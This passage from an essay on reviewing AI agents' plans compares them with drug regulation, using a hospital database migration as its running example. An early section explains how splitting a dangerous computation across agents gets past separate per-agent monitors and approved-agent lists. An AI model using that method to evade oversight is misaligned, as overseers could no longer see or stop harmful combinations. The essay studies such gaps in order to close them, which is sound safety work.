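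Franco and Gershenson conclude only that nobody can verify every agent, not that safe agents are impossible. A reviewer can make the problem much less severe by restricting plans to steps whose effects the reviewer can state in advance. This restriction would allow "delete the old patient database" but exclude "run whatever script the agent thinks necessary."

### How often steps depend on each other

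To find out whether conjunctive dependencies occur in practice, Spera examined 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks in which AI systems use several tools. He found at least one such dependency in 42.6 percent of them (47.4 percent in ToolBench G3 and 36.5 percent in TaskBench). TaskBench labels which tools depend on which. For ToolBench, Spera used an automated rule to infer the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the sample, with substantial agreement between them. He plans to repeat the count on two more benchmarks, one of which explicitly states the preconditions of some actions.

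These figures show that conjunction is common, but they include harmless cases. For example, a travel agent that needs both a flight and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary counts towards the 42.6 percent. Spera did not count how many of the combinations could do harm, and he says the results do not show that any particular safety incident occurred. The figures do weaken one possible defence of step review, that the steps in agents' plans rarely depend on each other in this way.

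### Drug interactions and split plans

Drug regulators deal with combinations too. Two drugs can each be safe alone but dangerous together, for instance if one stops the liver from breaking down the other. A company can test its new drug with the few medicines that seem most likely to interact with it, and the label can warn doctors about them. But the company cannot run a trial for every combination, and the regulator cannot know what each patient will be taking in five years. Someone on 10 medicines has the same 45 pairs and 120 triples as a 10-step plan. The plan's reviewer has an advantage because the plan lists the combination before any step is taken.

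Splitting the plan removes that advantage. A hospital department that sees only its own step is much like a regulator who knows about one drug but not the others a patient takes. Some laws forbid developers to split a project to avoid review, but the hospital's plan could be split simply because of how its departments divide the work.

Franco and Gershenson prove that better reviewers would not solve this. In their example, one agent runs the first part of a dangerous computation and sends the result to another agent, which runs the rest. Neither part is equivalent to the dangerous program, so if each agent has its own monitor, both monitors will let the work through, even if each could recognise the complete program perfectly. A single monitor that reads everything both agents do can put the parts together, and then has only the ordinary difficulty of judging one agent's work. Someone at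 the hospital therefore has to see all three requests, which may be hard to arrange when the agents belong to different organisations. Experiments are needed to find out how often that person would notice the danger.

A list of approved agents doesn't solve the problem either. Franco and Gershenson imagine some agents that send a number and others that run a dangerous program if they receive their own number. Every agent is harmless by itself, and so is any sender paired with a receiver that has a different number. Any list that permits all the harmless pairs must include every sender and every receiver, so it also permits the dangerous pairs, whose numbers match. A stricter list could leave out the receivers, but that would also ban many harmless pairs.

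A list of approved steps has the same problem. Suppose the hospital has deleted its old database. Seven-day backups are then tolerable with a five-day pause in the checks, and 30-day backups are tolerable with a ten-day pause. A list that allows both plans must include all four settings, so it also allows seven-day backups with a ten-day pause, which is unsafe. No such list can permit exactly the safe combinations, because whether one setting is safe depends on the other.

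### When step review is enough

Defenders of step review can rightly reply that the theorem concerns reviewers who judge each step in isolation, and that the standard for approving a step can take the other steps into account.

An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves. It therefore stays true after any number of permitted steps, in any order, so a reviewer can check each step against it without checking the combinations. For the hospital, a suitable invariant would be that a good copy of every record will last until at least two days after the next integrity check, which leaves staff time to restore anything missing. Shortening backup retention and pausing the checks both preserve this while the old database exists. Deleting the database then breaks it, because the only good copies left will expire in 7 days and the next check is 10 days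 away. If the hospital deleted the database and paused the checks first, the reviewer would have to refuse the shorter retention instead.

The reviewer still handles one step at a time, but must know what earlier steps have changed. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a method for evaluating the safety of AI agents that use tools, defines which next actions are safe based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. It also requires that the agent still be able to finish its task, which matters for plans that are dangerous to leave half done. For example, a hospital with half its wards on a new record system and half on the old one may be worse off than if it had never started switching.

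Software can enforce such conditions if someone writes them as formal rules. The guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reject every agent request that breaks a stated rule. In one set of tests, the agent handles flight reservations, and some customers ask for refunds on tickets that don't allow them. The guarantee covers only requirements that people can express as formal rules.

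*ToolGuardian* (2026) applies rules to combinations of actions as well as to single actions, by taking the agent's earlier actions into account. Single actions were fairly easy to judge. Without the rules that connect where data comes from with where it goes, the system still judged single actions correctly but failed to block some harmful combinations. Running the rules took little computing time compared with other parts of the system. Writing and testing them, including the exceptions for legitimate behaviour, took more effort.

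A shared budget is simpler where it applies. The hospital can track its safety margin, which is the recovery window minus the detection delay. With 30-day backups and nightly checks, the margin is about 29 days. If staff need 2 days to restore records, the plan can use up to 27 days of it. Cutting the backups to 7 days uses 23, and pausing the checks for ten days uses another 9. The total of 32 is over the limit, so the reviewer refuses whichever request comes second. The planner could instead ask for a 4-day pause, which uses only 3.

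A budget works even when a plan is split between teams, because the storage team only has to know how many days are left, not what the database team did. But the teams must share one budget. If each had its own 27 days, both requests would pass. A budget also needs a quantity that adds up, as days do. When a harm depends on one particular combination of steps, there may be no such quantity to limit.

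Reviewers might try to ration the probability of failure. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for three layers of safety checks on an AI agent. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, then all three do so with probability at least *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> − 2. If each layer is 99 percent reliable, the chance that all three work is at least 97 percent, even if their failures are related. Applying this sum to steps instead of layers is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same. A 40-step plan with a 1 percent limit on its total chance of failure could allow each step a 0.025 percent chance. But the hospital's records can disappear even when all three steps work exactly as intended, so no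 limit on each step's chance of failure would save them.

### Contracts between steps

An assume-guarantee contract states what one part of a system guarantees, provided that certain assumptions about the other parts are true. A reviewer then checks whether the guarantees of some parts satisfy the assumptions of others. The contract for the hospital's deletion step could guarantee that no records will be lost, assuming that an integrity check runs at least two days before the last good backup expires. The storage team guarantees that it will keep backups for 7 days, and the database team guarantees that checks will resume after 10 days. These guarantees do not satisfy the deletion step's assumption, and anyone who compares the three statements can see this before the plan begins. With the invariant, the problem might not come to light until the last step. Comparing the contracts is still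 a kind of whole-plan review, but the reviewer reads three sentences instead of three technical procedures.

Software engineers use contracts to combine parts that they have checked separately. In *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a small data-storage program in two languages, one of them designed to prevent certain memory errors. They verified the two parts separately, using contracts that limited what each could pass to the other, and then proved that the combined program was safe. Spera writes that better component design cannot fix the failure he describes. This claim is too strong if the design includes contracts, because a contract can specify which combinations must not occur for a part to work correctly.

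Bensalem and colleagues use contracts to connect their three layers, so that each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption the next one needs. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave people alone during rest periods. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the instructions and the care home's policies. The second checks conditions in the building and blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way there. The third controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer could do all of this, because some of the facts become available only after the plan has started. Reviewers of a plan have the same difficulty. If the deletion depends on the copy being complete, they can make this an assumption of the contract and add a hold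 point after the copying and before the deletion, where someone confirms that the copy is complete.

A contract guarantees nothing once one of its assumptions is false. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions move further from the assumptions, but this requires a way to measure the distance between plans, and nobody has a suitable measure for plans written by language models. They also leave open how to extend their contracts to several agents that influence one another, as the agents in an open agency might.

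People and agents can also make false statements that pass every check. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study of systems with several language models, examined artificial tasks in which an action needs a valid proof of authorisation. The system rejected invalid proofs as long as every action went through the check, but a compromised signer could supply a false claim that satisfied the policy. False claims can also be made in good faith. At the hospital, the storage team might certify that last night's backup is sound when nobody has tried to restore anything from it. The contracts would still fit together, but the records could be lost if the backup turned out to be unusable.

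### Harms that the invariant leaves out

An invariant protects only against the harms it covers, even if it is true and well enforced. The language Wu and colleagues use prevents one class of memory errors, but a program written in it can still crash by dividing by zero. They had to rule that out separately by requiring that a certain number never be zero.

The hospital's invariant likewise covers only lost records. Suppose one step copies real records to the rehearsal server because the dummy records lack the old system's odd formats, and another step gives the software vendor's engineers access to that server. Neither step destroys a record, so both satisfy the invariant, but together they let people outside the hospital read patients' medical histories. The invariant does not make step review any better at preventing this harm.

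A broader invariant would help with some harms nobody has thought of. The hospital could require that staff always be able to return every system to its state on the previous day. This would cover lost allergy entries, scrambled appointments and many unlisted faults, as long as someone noticed them within the day. It would not cover the leak, because the engineers would remember what they had read even after the server was restored. A reviewer would still have to read the whole plan, looking first for harms that nobody could undo.

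## Decision theory: harm that cannot be undone in time

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and cannot get the afternoon back. Reviewers need a narrower definition of irreversibility, and comparing drugs with plans suggests two.

A harm is irreversible if nobody can restore whoever or whatever suffered it, and a decision is irreversible if changing it later no longer protects anyone. A death from a drug's side effects is an irreversible harm, but the approval behind it is a reversible decision, because withdrawing the drug protects everyone who has not yet taken it. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the power to remove a drug from the market makes its approval reversible in practice.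 When the hospital loses its allergy records, both the harm and the decision are irreversible, because there is no second set of records that withdrawing approval could protect.

Carpenter also warns that the most severe risks from AI models could create conditions that are hard to escape. A much smaller plan can create such conditions too if it runs only once.

### Harm before withdrawal

The number of people a drug harms before its withdrawal is roughly

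rate of harm × number of users × delay.

Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in 1 in 10,000 users a year, 2 million people take it each year, and the regulator withdraws it after 4 years. The drug then kills 800 people (0.0001 × 2,000,000 × 4). Had it stayed on sale for 20 years, it would have killed 4,000, so withdrawal prevents 3,200 deaths. The figures are invented, and actual delays vary widely, but even slow surveillance can prevent most of the harm when a drug has many future users.

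Some plans have future users too. A software vendor might sell the hospital's migration plan to 200 hospitals with the same fault in their data. If one hospital migrates each week and the first discovers its loss on day 10, two hospitals have lost records by then, and a prompt warning protects the other 198. If all 200 migrate on the same weekend, the warning protects none of them. Operators can make a repeated plan more like a drug by spacing out the runs.

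### When monitoring comes in time

For a plan that runs once, monitoring can reverse the harm only if

detection delay + stopping time < recovery window.

Stopping time is how long people need to halt the agents and undo the damage. At the hospital, the checks find the error on day 10 and staff need 2 days to restore the records, for a total of 12 days, but the last good backup expires on day 7.

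Small improvements in speed have different effects in the two cases. Withdrawing the drug a month sooner saves about 17 people, whether the delay falls from 48 months to 47 or from 12 to 11. Cutting the hospital's detection delay from 10 days to 8 saves no records, but cutting it from 6 to 4 saves all of them.

Discovery also depends on luck. Suppose that during the pause in checks, a nurse or doctor has a 10 percent chance each day of noticing a missing allergy. Discovery would take 10 days on average, but there is a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) that someone notices within 5 days, in time to restore the backup. A reviewer should therefore ask how likely people are to find an error within the window, because the average delay can make timely discovery seem more or less likely than it is.

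### What counts as undoing a step

To estimate a recovery window, reviewers need to know what undoing each step would involve. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies agents' actions as exactly reversible, compensable, recoverable with difficulty, or irreversible. An agent at the hospital could exactly restore a screen layout, compensate for a mistaken appointment letter by sending a correction, and rebuild a lost appointment schedule with difficulty. If it sent a medical history to the wrong address and a stranger read it, it could not reverse the disclosure.

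*Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nobody can compensate for it or if compensating for it would cost too much. The paper also distinguishes an agent's beliefs from its effects on the world. Software can always remove recent beliefs by cutting the text the agent works from, but it can reverse only some of the agent's actions.

An undo command may therefore restore less than it seems to. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing recovery by its consequences, since cancelling an action does not remove data that someone has already copied. For example, an agent can change the hospital's backup setting from 7 days back to 30 in a second, but this does not restore the backups that expired in the meantime.

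*Can You Undo It?* also lists what a credible claim of restoration needs: the earlier state, authority to restore it, a tested method, protection for later work, and no irreversible effects outside the system. The hospital therefore needs a sound backup, permission to use it, and a successful practice restoration. Staff also have to keep the prescriptions that doctors have entered since the backup. Restoring the record will not help a patient who has already received a drug they are allergic to.

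*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing an external effect, such as a payment or a deletion, were rarer still. One system, *POLAR* (2026), works out the recovery steps before approval so that a reviewer can inspect them. According to its paper, people could audit the rollbacks of earlier systems only afterwards. Seeing the steps beforehand is especially useful for a plan that runs once, because the reviewer can check whether the repair could be finished in time.

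### Small samples and single plans

The earlier claim that seeing no liver failure among 3,000 patients puts the risk below about 1 in 1,000 comes from the "rule of three". If the true risk is *p* and patients' outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so we can be 95 percent confident that the risk is no higher than 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

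A drug can cause a lot of harm even if no one was harmed in its trial. The drug that kills 1 in 10,000 users a year would cause no deaths in 74 percent of one-year trials with 3,000 patients, but it would kill about 200 people a year on the market. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) restate the rule as a warning that if none of *n* patients has a reaction, three of another *n* patients still could. Most trials are large enough to detect benefits but not harms, according to BMJ (2017).

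The rule treats patients as comparable draws from one population, which is only approximately true even for drugs. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* notes that the patients who take a drug once it is on sale include people who have other illnesses or take other medicines.

If the hospital will run a plan only once, reviewers have no real runs to examine beforehand. Even if the run succeeded, the same method would only put the failure rate below 95 percent, which is of almost no use to the next hospital.

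Reviewers can borrow evidence from similar cases, but the value of that evidence depends heavily on how similar the cases are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) considers a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 180 in 10,000, or 12 times the old risk. A radiologist with good reason to think the two agents similar would be less pessimistic.

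Suppose a vendor's records show 3 failures in 400 migrations at other hospitals, and a hospital has completed 20 rehearsals of its own migration without a failure. If all 420 runs are comparable, the failure rate is about 0.7 percent. If only the rehearsals count, it could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The reviewer has to decide which differences between the hospitals matter, including any in how the steps are combined.

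Reviewers can easily overlook a difference in the steps. If the earlier hospitals kept backups for 30 days, they may have made the same copying errors and repaired them, leaving no permanent losses to report. Their results would then be poor evidence about a plan with 7-day backups. It would be better to count copying errors than lost records.

Sometimes a single plan provides a large sample. The hospital might have 200,000 patient records. If staff compare a random 3,000 with the originals and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 records are wrong. That could still mean errors in up to about 200 records, so comparing all of them is better if software can do it. Either comparison has to happen while the originals still exist.

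### The value of waiting

Reviewers often cannot get enough evidence before a plan starts, so they may want to collect more before its irreversible steps. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the economic argument for doing so, and Claude Henry published a related result the same year. The standard example is a forest that a developer could turn into farmland. If people may later learn that the forest is worth more than they thought, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, because they can still develop it later. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value.

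The hospital's decision about its old database has the same structure. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the new copy is incomplete, in which case deleting the old database would cause a loss of $500,000. Keeping the old database for another 10 days costs $10,000 in storage and security, and a check during that time would reveal any error. If records were missing, staff could copy them for $20,000 before deleting the old database.

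If the hospital deletes now, its expected cost is $50,000 (10 percent of $500,000). If it waits, its expected cost is $12,000 ($10,000 plus 10 percent of $20,000). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected cost of deleting now | Expected cost of waiting 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $50,000 | $12,000 |
| No check runs during the wait | $50,000 | $60,000 |
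| Staff can reverse the deletion and repair the copy for $20,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| The chance of an incomplete copy is 1 percent | $5,000 | $10,200 |

OECD's *Quasi-option value* says the argument for waiting needs uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The second and third rows remove learning and irreversibility, and waiting becomes the worse choice. In the last row, the hospital could still learn something, but the information is not worth $10,000. With these costs, waiting is the better choice if the chance of an incomplete copy is above about 2 percent. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) also defends the original theory by pointing out that it never implied people should avoid every irreversible action.

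The example also shows a weakness in asking reviewers only to approve or refuse. Suppose refusing the deletion means keeping the old database permanently, at a cost of $100,000. A reviewer with only those two choices would approve immediate deletion, at an expected cost of $50,000. Letting the reviewer decide later saves another $38,000.

These results depend on estimates that may be poor. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The hospital's reviewers might likewise gain more from checking the $500,000 figure than from refining the theory.

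That figure may also fail to reflect that some losses differ in kind from others, as the extinction of a species does. Sunstein separates this concern from the value of keeping options open, and he doesn't claim that such losses are infinitely bad. But if a missing allergy record could kill a patient, the reviewers should consider that possibility explicitly instead of only including it in an average.

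### Buying time in the plan

The simplest way to keep an option open is to put irreversible steps last. If the hospital copies the records, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, it can find an error while the original still exists. Reviewers should also look for less obvious irreversible steps. Shortening the backup period to 7 days removes older backups immediately, so that step also belongs near the end.

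Some plans cannot follow this order. For example, a supplier may require a non-refundable payment before delivering anything the hospital can test. Leaving the irreversible step until last can also make reviewers hesitate to stop a plan, because the hospital has already paid for everything else.

As the table shows, a hold point before the deletion is worth the delay only if the reviewers will learn more during it. Waiting ten days with the checks paused would achieve little. The hold can end once the copy passes the test the reviewers set beforehand, and it should come at a point where the hospital can safely stop.

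Hold points take up reviewers' time. An organisation that runs 1,000 plans of 40 steps each day carries out 40,000 steps. If 5 percent of them need a 10-minute review, the reviews take about 333 hours, or a full day's work for 42 people. It therefore makes sense to reserve most holds for steps that are hard to undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends requiring more evidence and independent review as an action becomes harder to repair. Better targeting may not reduce interruptions, though. When *Can You Undo It?* replayed recorded agent actions, taking exposure into account improved the coverage of its approval rules but slightly increased the number of harmless actions that needed approval. Its results do not show that the system reduces harm in practice.

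Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil companies that may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore site contains enough oil. The need to drill strengthens the case for some development, but not necessarily for developing the whole site. The hospital may need to move one ward to find out whether nurses can find allergies quickly in the new system. The original argument for waiting still applies when research, such as a comparison of the two databases, can answer the question without the irreversible step.

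The size of the first exposure depends on how quickly it produces information. One ward may be enough to reveal a confusing screen. But if an unusual allergy format appears in only 1 record in 1,000, the hospital needs to move about 3,000 records to have a 95 percent chance of including one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* shows why a small pilot can mislead. In its example, a hospital puts 100 low-risk heart patients in beds without heart monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3 percent.

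Economic theory is less definite about how large a first step should be than about whether to delay an all-or-nothing choice. Economists have disputed whether the prospect of learning always favours a smaller irreversible commitment when people can choose any amount. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

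The hospital could instead lengthen the recovery window. It could lock the old database for 30 days, so that nobody uses it by mistake, and then delete it. If repair takes 2 days, staff would have 28 days to notice a missing allergy. With the same 10 percent daily chance of discovery, the chance of noticing in time rises from 41 percent to 95 percent. But storage would cost more, and thieves would have longer to steal the medical histories, which the deletion was meant to prevent. Running a check before the deletion would probably be cheaper.

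### When waiting does the damage

All these remedies depend on the situation not getting much worse during the delay. It may get much worse, for drugs as well as plans. Suppose the drug that kills 1 in 10,000 users a year also saves 1 in 1,000. With 2 million users, it saves 2,000 lives a year. If an extra year of trials delayed the drug, those 2,000 people would die, which is more than the 800 it kills in the 4 years before withdrawal.

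Climate policy has the same difficulty. The OECD notes that governments cannot recover money spent on controlling emissions, but that warming may also cause irreversible damage while they wait for better evidence. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and argues that acting early on climate change may be the way to preserve future choices.

An agent's plan can raise this choice within minutes. If attackers were copying 5,000 patient records an hour, a hospital's agents might propose disconnecting the network, which would permanently destroy some unsaved work. Holding the plan for two hours would let the attackers take another 10,000 records, which nobody could get back either.

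The hospital can avoid some of this delay by reviewing its emergency plan before an attack. The reviewers can specify what evidence of an attack the agents need, which parts of the network the agents may disconnect, and what they should do if nobody answers a request for approval. If nobody answers, the agents should keep waiting to delete the old database. But during an attack that meets the agreed conditions, they should disconnect the network, as long as this will not cut off equipment keeping patients alive.

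## The drug record: what surveillance caught and how late

Noticing and stopping a drug's harms has usually taken years, but a plan's recovery window may last only days. The length and causes of those delays therefore matter to anyone who wants to copy drug surveillance for plans.

### How often the FDA acts after approval

Most approval trials involve fewer than 1,000 patients, followed for six months or less, according to Fortune (2017). Moore and Furberg, in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, studied the 20 therapeutic drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The median number of patients who took a drug in efficacy trials was 580 for drugs with a standard review and 104 for those with an expedited review. If none of 104 patients has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be almost 3 percent, by the rule of three.

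*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tracked, until February 2017, all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and public safety communications. There were 123 of these events, affecting 71 of the drugs (32 percent). The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, and a quarter of the affected drugs had their first event more than 6 years after approval.

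Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. In Canada, *How safe are new drugs?* counted 22 withdrawals among 528 drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, 19 of them for safety reasons. Surveillance therefore usually leaves a drug on sale but changes how doctors use it. The operator of a running plan can make similar partial corrections, such as removing an agent's access to one database.

Postmarket safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on a surrogate end point. This fits the concern that weaker evidence at approval leaves more risks to be discovered later, though these drugs may also differ in toxicity and in how closely doctors monitor patients. The count also depends on what qualifies as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* included ordinary new label warnings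 and found at least one safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs.

In 2007 Congress let the FDA require studies after approval and told it to set up active surveillance. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compares drugs approved before and after the law took effect to see whether the FDA became faster. It covers 560 approvals from 2001 to 2019, and the FDA had taken a safety action on 130 of them (23.2 percent) by the end of 2024. The time to a first action did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the estimate was imprecise, and the data are consistent with a large improvement as well as with none. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to it fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

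All these studies count FDA actions rather than people harmed, and a drug with no safety action may have had too few users for anyone to notice a problem. In the newer part of Doernberg and colleagues' sample, drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long to reach a first action. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* quotes their explanation that harm is hard to detect when few patients take a drug. Harm from most AI plans would be at least as hard to detect.

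### From the first report to withdrawal

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked at drugs that at least one country had withdrawn, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. They searched for the first published report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. The table gives the median intervals in years.

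| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 | 4 |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 | 3 |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 | 10 |

The medians of separate intervals need not add up to the median of the whole interval. For a quarter of the drugs launched after 1960, the first withdrawal came at least 8 years after the first report.

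The newer drugs look better partly because the study could not count slow withdrawals that had not happened yet. A drug launched in 2003 could enter the sample only if some country withdrew it within about 10 years, whereas a drug launched in 1963 had 50. Even with this bias, Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent shortening of the time from first report to withdrawal among drugs launched after 1960. Drugs whose reactions came to light sooner also left the market no faster after the first report, so detecting a problem and acting on it appear to be separate difficulties.

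Regulators act slowly partly because the first evidence is often weak. For 71 percent of the withdrawn drugs, the best evidence available was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. A case report can show that a patient took a drug and then had liver failure, but usually not that the drug caused it. Regulators have come to rely on such reports less often, doing so for 9 of the 26 withdrawn drugs launched from 2000 to 2008. Regulators in different countries also disagreed, withdrawing 179 of the drugs in only one country and 43 worldwide. The withdrawals alone don't show whether some countries left dangerous drugs on sale or others removed useful ones.

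In the hospital example, stopping time was the 2 days staff need to restore the records. Judging by the drug record, it should probably also include the time people spend arguing about whether the alarm is real. If a nurse reports one missing allergy, the IT department may suspect a typing error and wait for more reports. The reviewers can shorten the argument by deciding in advance that, say, two missing entries are enough to stop the migration.

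### What doctors do not report

Surveillance has long depended on doctors and patients choosing to report suspected reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had gone unreported. For serious reactions, the median was 80 percent in general practice and 95 percent in hospitals.

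Even distinctive reactions go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is often fatal, makes large areas of skin die and peel away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. Hazell and Shakir's review is now 20 years old, but García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still call under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems.

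A system that misses 94 percent of cases can still work if there are enough cases. The invented drug from the earlier example kills 200 of its 2 million users a year. If doctors report 6 percent of those deaths, the regulator receives 12 reports, which may be enough to notice the problem if the manner of death is unusual. With 20,000 users, the same drug causes 2 deaths a year, and the regulator can expect one report about every eight years.

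Operators of AI agents have an advantage here, because software can record every step an agent takes without relying on voluntary reports. But a log of the migration would show that an agent deleted a database, not that some patients' allergies were missing from the copy. Someone on the wards may still have to report that. A busy nurse who finds an allergy missing might ask the patient, re-enter it and tell nobody, which would protect that patient but leave others unaware of the problem.

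### Studies that companies promised

When the FDA approves a drug with questions still unanswered, it can ask or require the company to answer them later. Before a 2007 law, the agency could only ask for written commitments, according to Mezher (2017) in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*. It can now fine companies that fail to do a required study.

Moore and Furberg found that by 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments (31 percent) for drugs approved in 2008, a finding Carpenter and Ezell cite. Companies had submitted another 8 for review, and 5 of the 20 drugs had acquired a new or expanded boxed warning. Doctors were therefore still learning important things about these drugs while many of the studies remained unfinished. Companies had not necessarily neglected those studies, since some take longer than five years for good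 reasons.

Later figures vary with what people count. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that of the 316 requirements the FDA set in fiscal year 2018, companies had completed 35 percent by the fiscal 2024 review, and 24 percent were delayed. Al-Faruque's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reports a much higher rate from Siebert and colleagues, who found that companies had completed 76 of 88 trials (86.4 percent) that the FDA had required or the companies had agreed to when the drugs were approved. But this count covers only trials, whereas the FDA's requirements also include other kinds of research, so the higher rate doesn't show that companies have become more diligent. The study also found that companies had published the results of safety trials less often than those of efficacy trials (75 percent against 94.4 percent).

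A promise to check something after a plan has finished could also go unkept, because the migration's project team may have moved on to other work by then. A hold point is more reliable where the check can be done before the deletion.

### Searching for harm instead of waiting for reports

The FDA created the Sentinel System to address under-reporting by looking for harm in health care records, mostly insurance claims. Insurers keep the records on their own computers, run analysis programs that Sentinel's staff send them, and return only summary results. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) reports over 1.3 billion person-years of data, with 128.7 million people actively enrolled. An analysis often takes months instead of several years, according to the Sentinel Initiative.

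One case shows how Sentinel works alongside older methods. After reading a doctor's published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker, FDA staff used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers, for what, and how often their blood sugar fell. Based on these and other data, the agency approved a new warning on the labels.

Sentinel can also search for unexpected harms, which would make it less dependent on doctors noticing them. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with industry, lists 8 products on which the agency had run such searches. The Sentinel Operations Center's assessment for 2022 to 2024 describes two searches that produced statistically significant alerts. The FDA looked into both and closed them without a full evaluation. Eight products are too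 few to show whether these widely used drugs had no hidden dangers or the method missed some.

According to the minutes, Sentinel has contributed to 12 labelling changes and 1 withdrawal since 2016, out of 784 analyses. These figures don't give a failure rate, because many analyses served other purposes and some gave useful reassurance. Between 2022 and 2024, for example, the agency concluded from 17 studies that it did not need to act.

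More seriously, Sentinel often lacks the data to study a question. A Sentinel System (2024) presentation cites a review of 330 safety concerns from 2016 to 2021. The FDA judged Sentinel's main analysis system insufficient for 197 of them (59.6 percent), often because the data lacked clinical detail. An insurance claim, for example, may record a blood test but not its result. Sentinel's staff are now linking claims to medical records to fill such gaps.

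Agents' logs can have the same weakness, as the missing allergies show. Before the plan starts, whoever designs the monitoring therefore has to identify the observation that would reveal each harm and arrange to record it.

### Rofecoxib: a common harm that reports could not settle

Merck sold rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs.

- **May 1999:** The FDA approved it. Trials in which roughly 5,000 patients took the drug had not shown an increased risk of heart attack or stroke.
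- **2000:** VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller. About 0.4 percent of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent on naproxen.
- **April 2002:** The FDA added the cardiovascular findings to the label.
- **September 2004:** Merck stopped a trial called APPROVe after finding more heart attacks and strokes among patients on rofecoxib than among those on a placebo, and withdrew the drug worldwide.

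The first strong signal came from a trial rather than from doctors' reports because many people who take painkillers for arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway. In the APPROVe trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005, Bresalier and colleagues found 1.50 serious clotting events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. A doctor with 100 such patients on the drug would see one or two events a year instead of slightly fewer than one, which is too small a difference for any doctor to recognise as the drug's effect.

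VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen but had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation and was later accused of playing down the danger. APPROVe settled the question, although Merck had designed it to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel.

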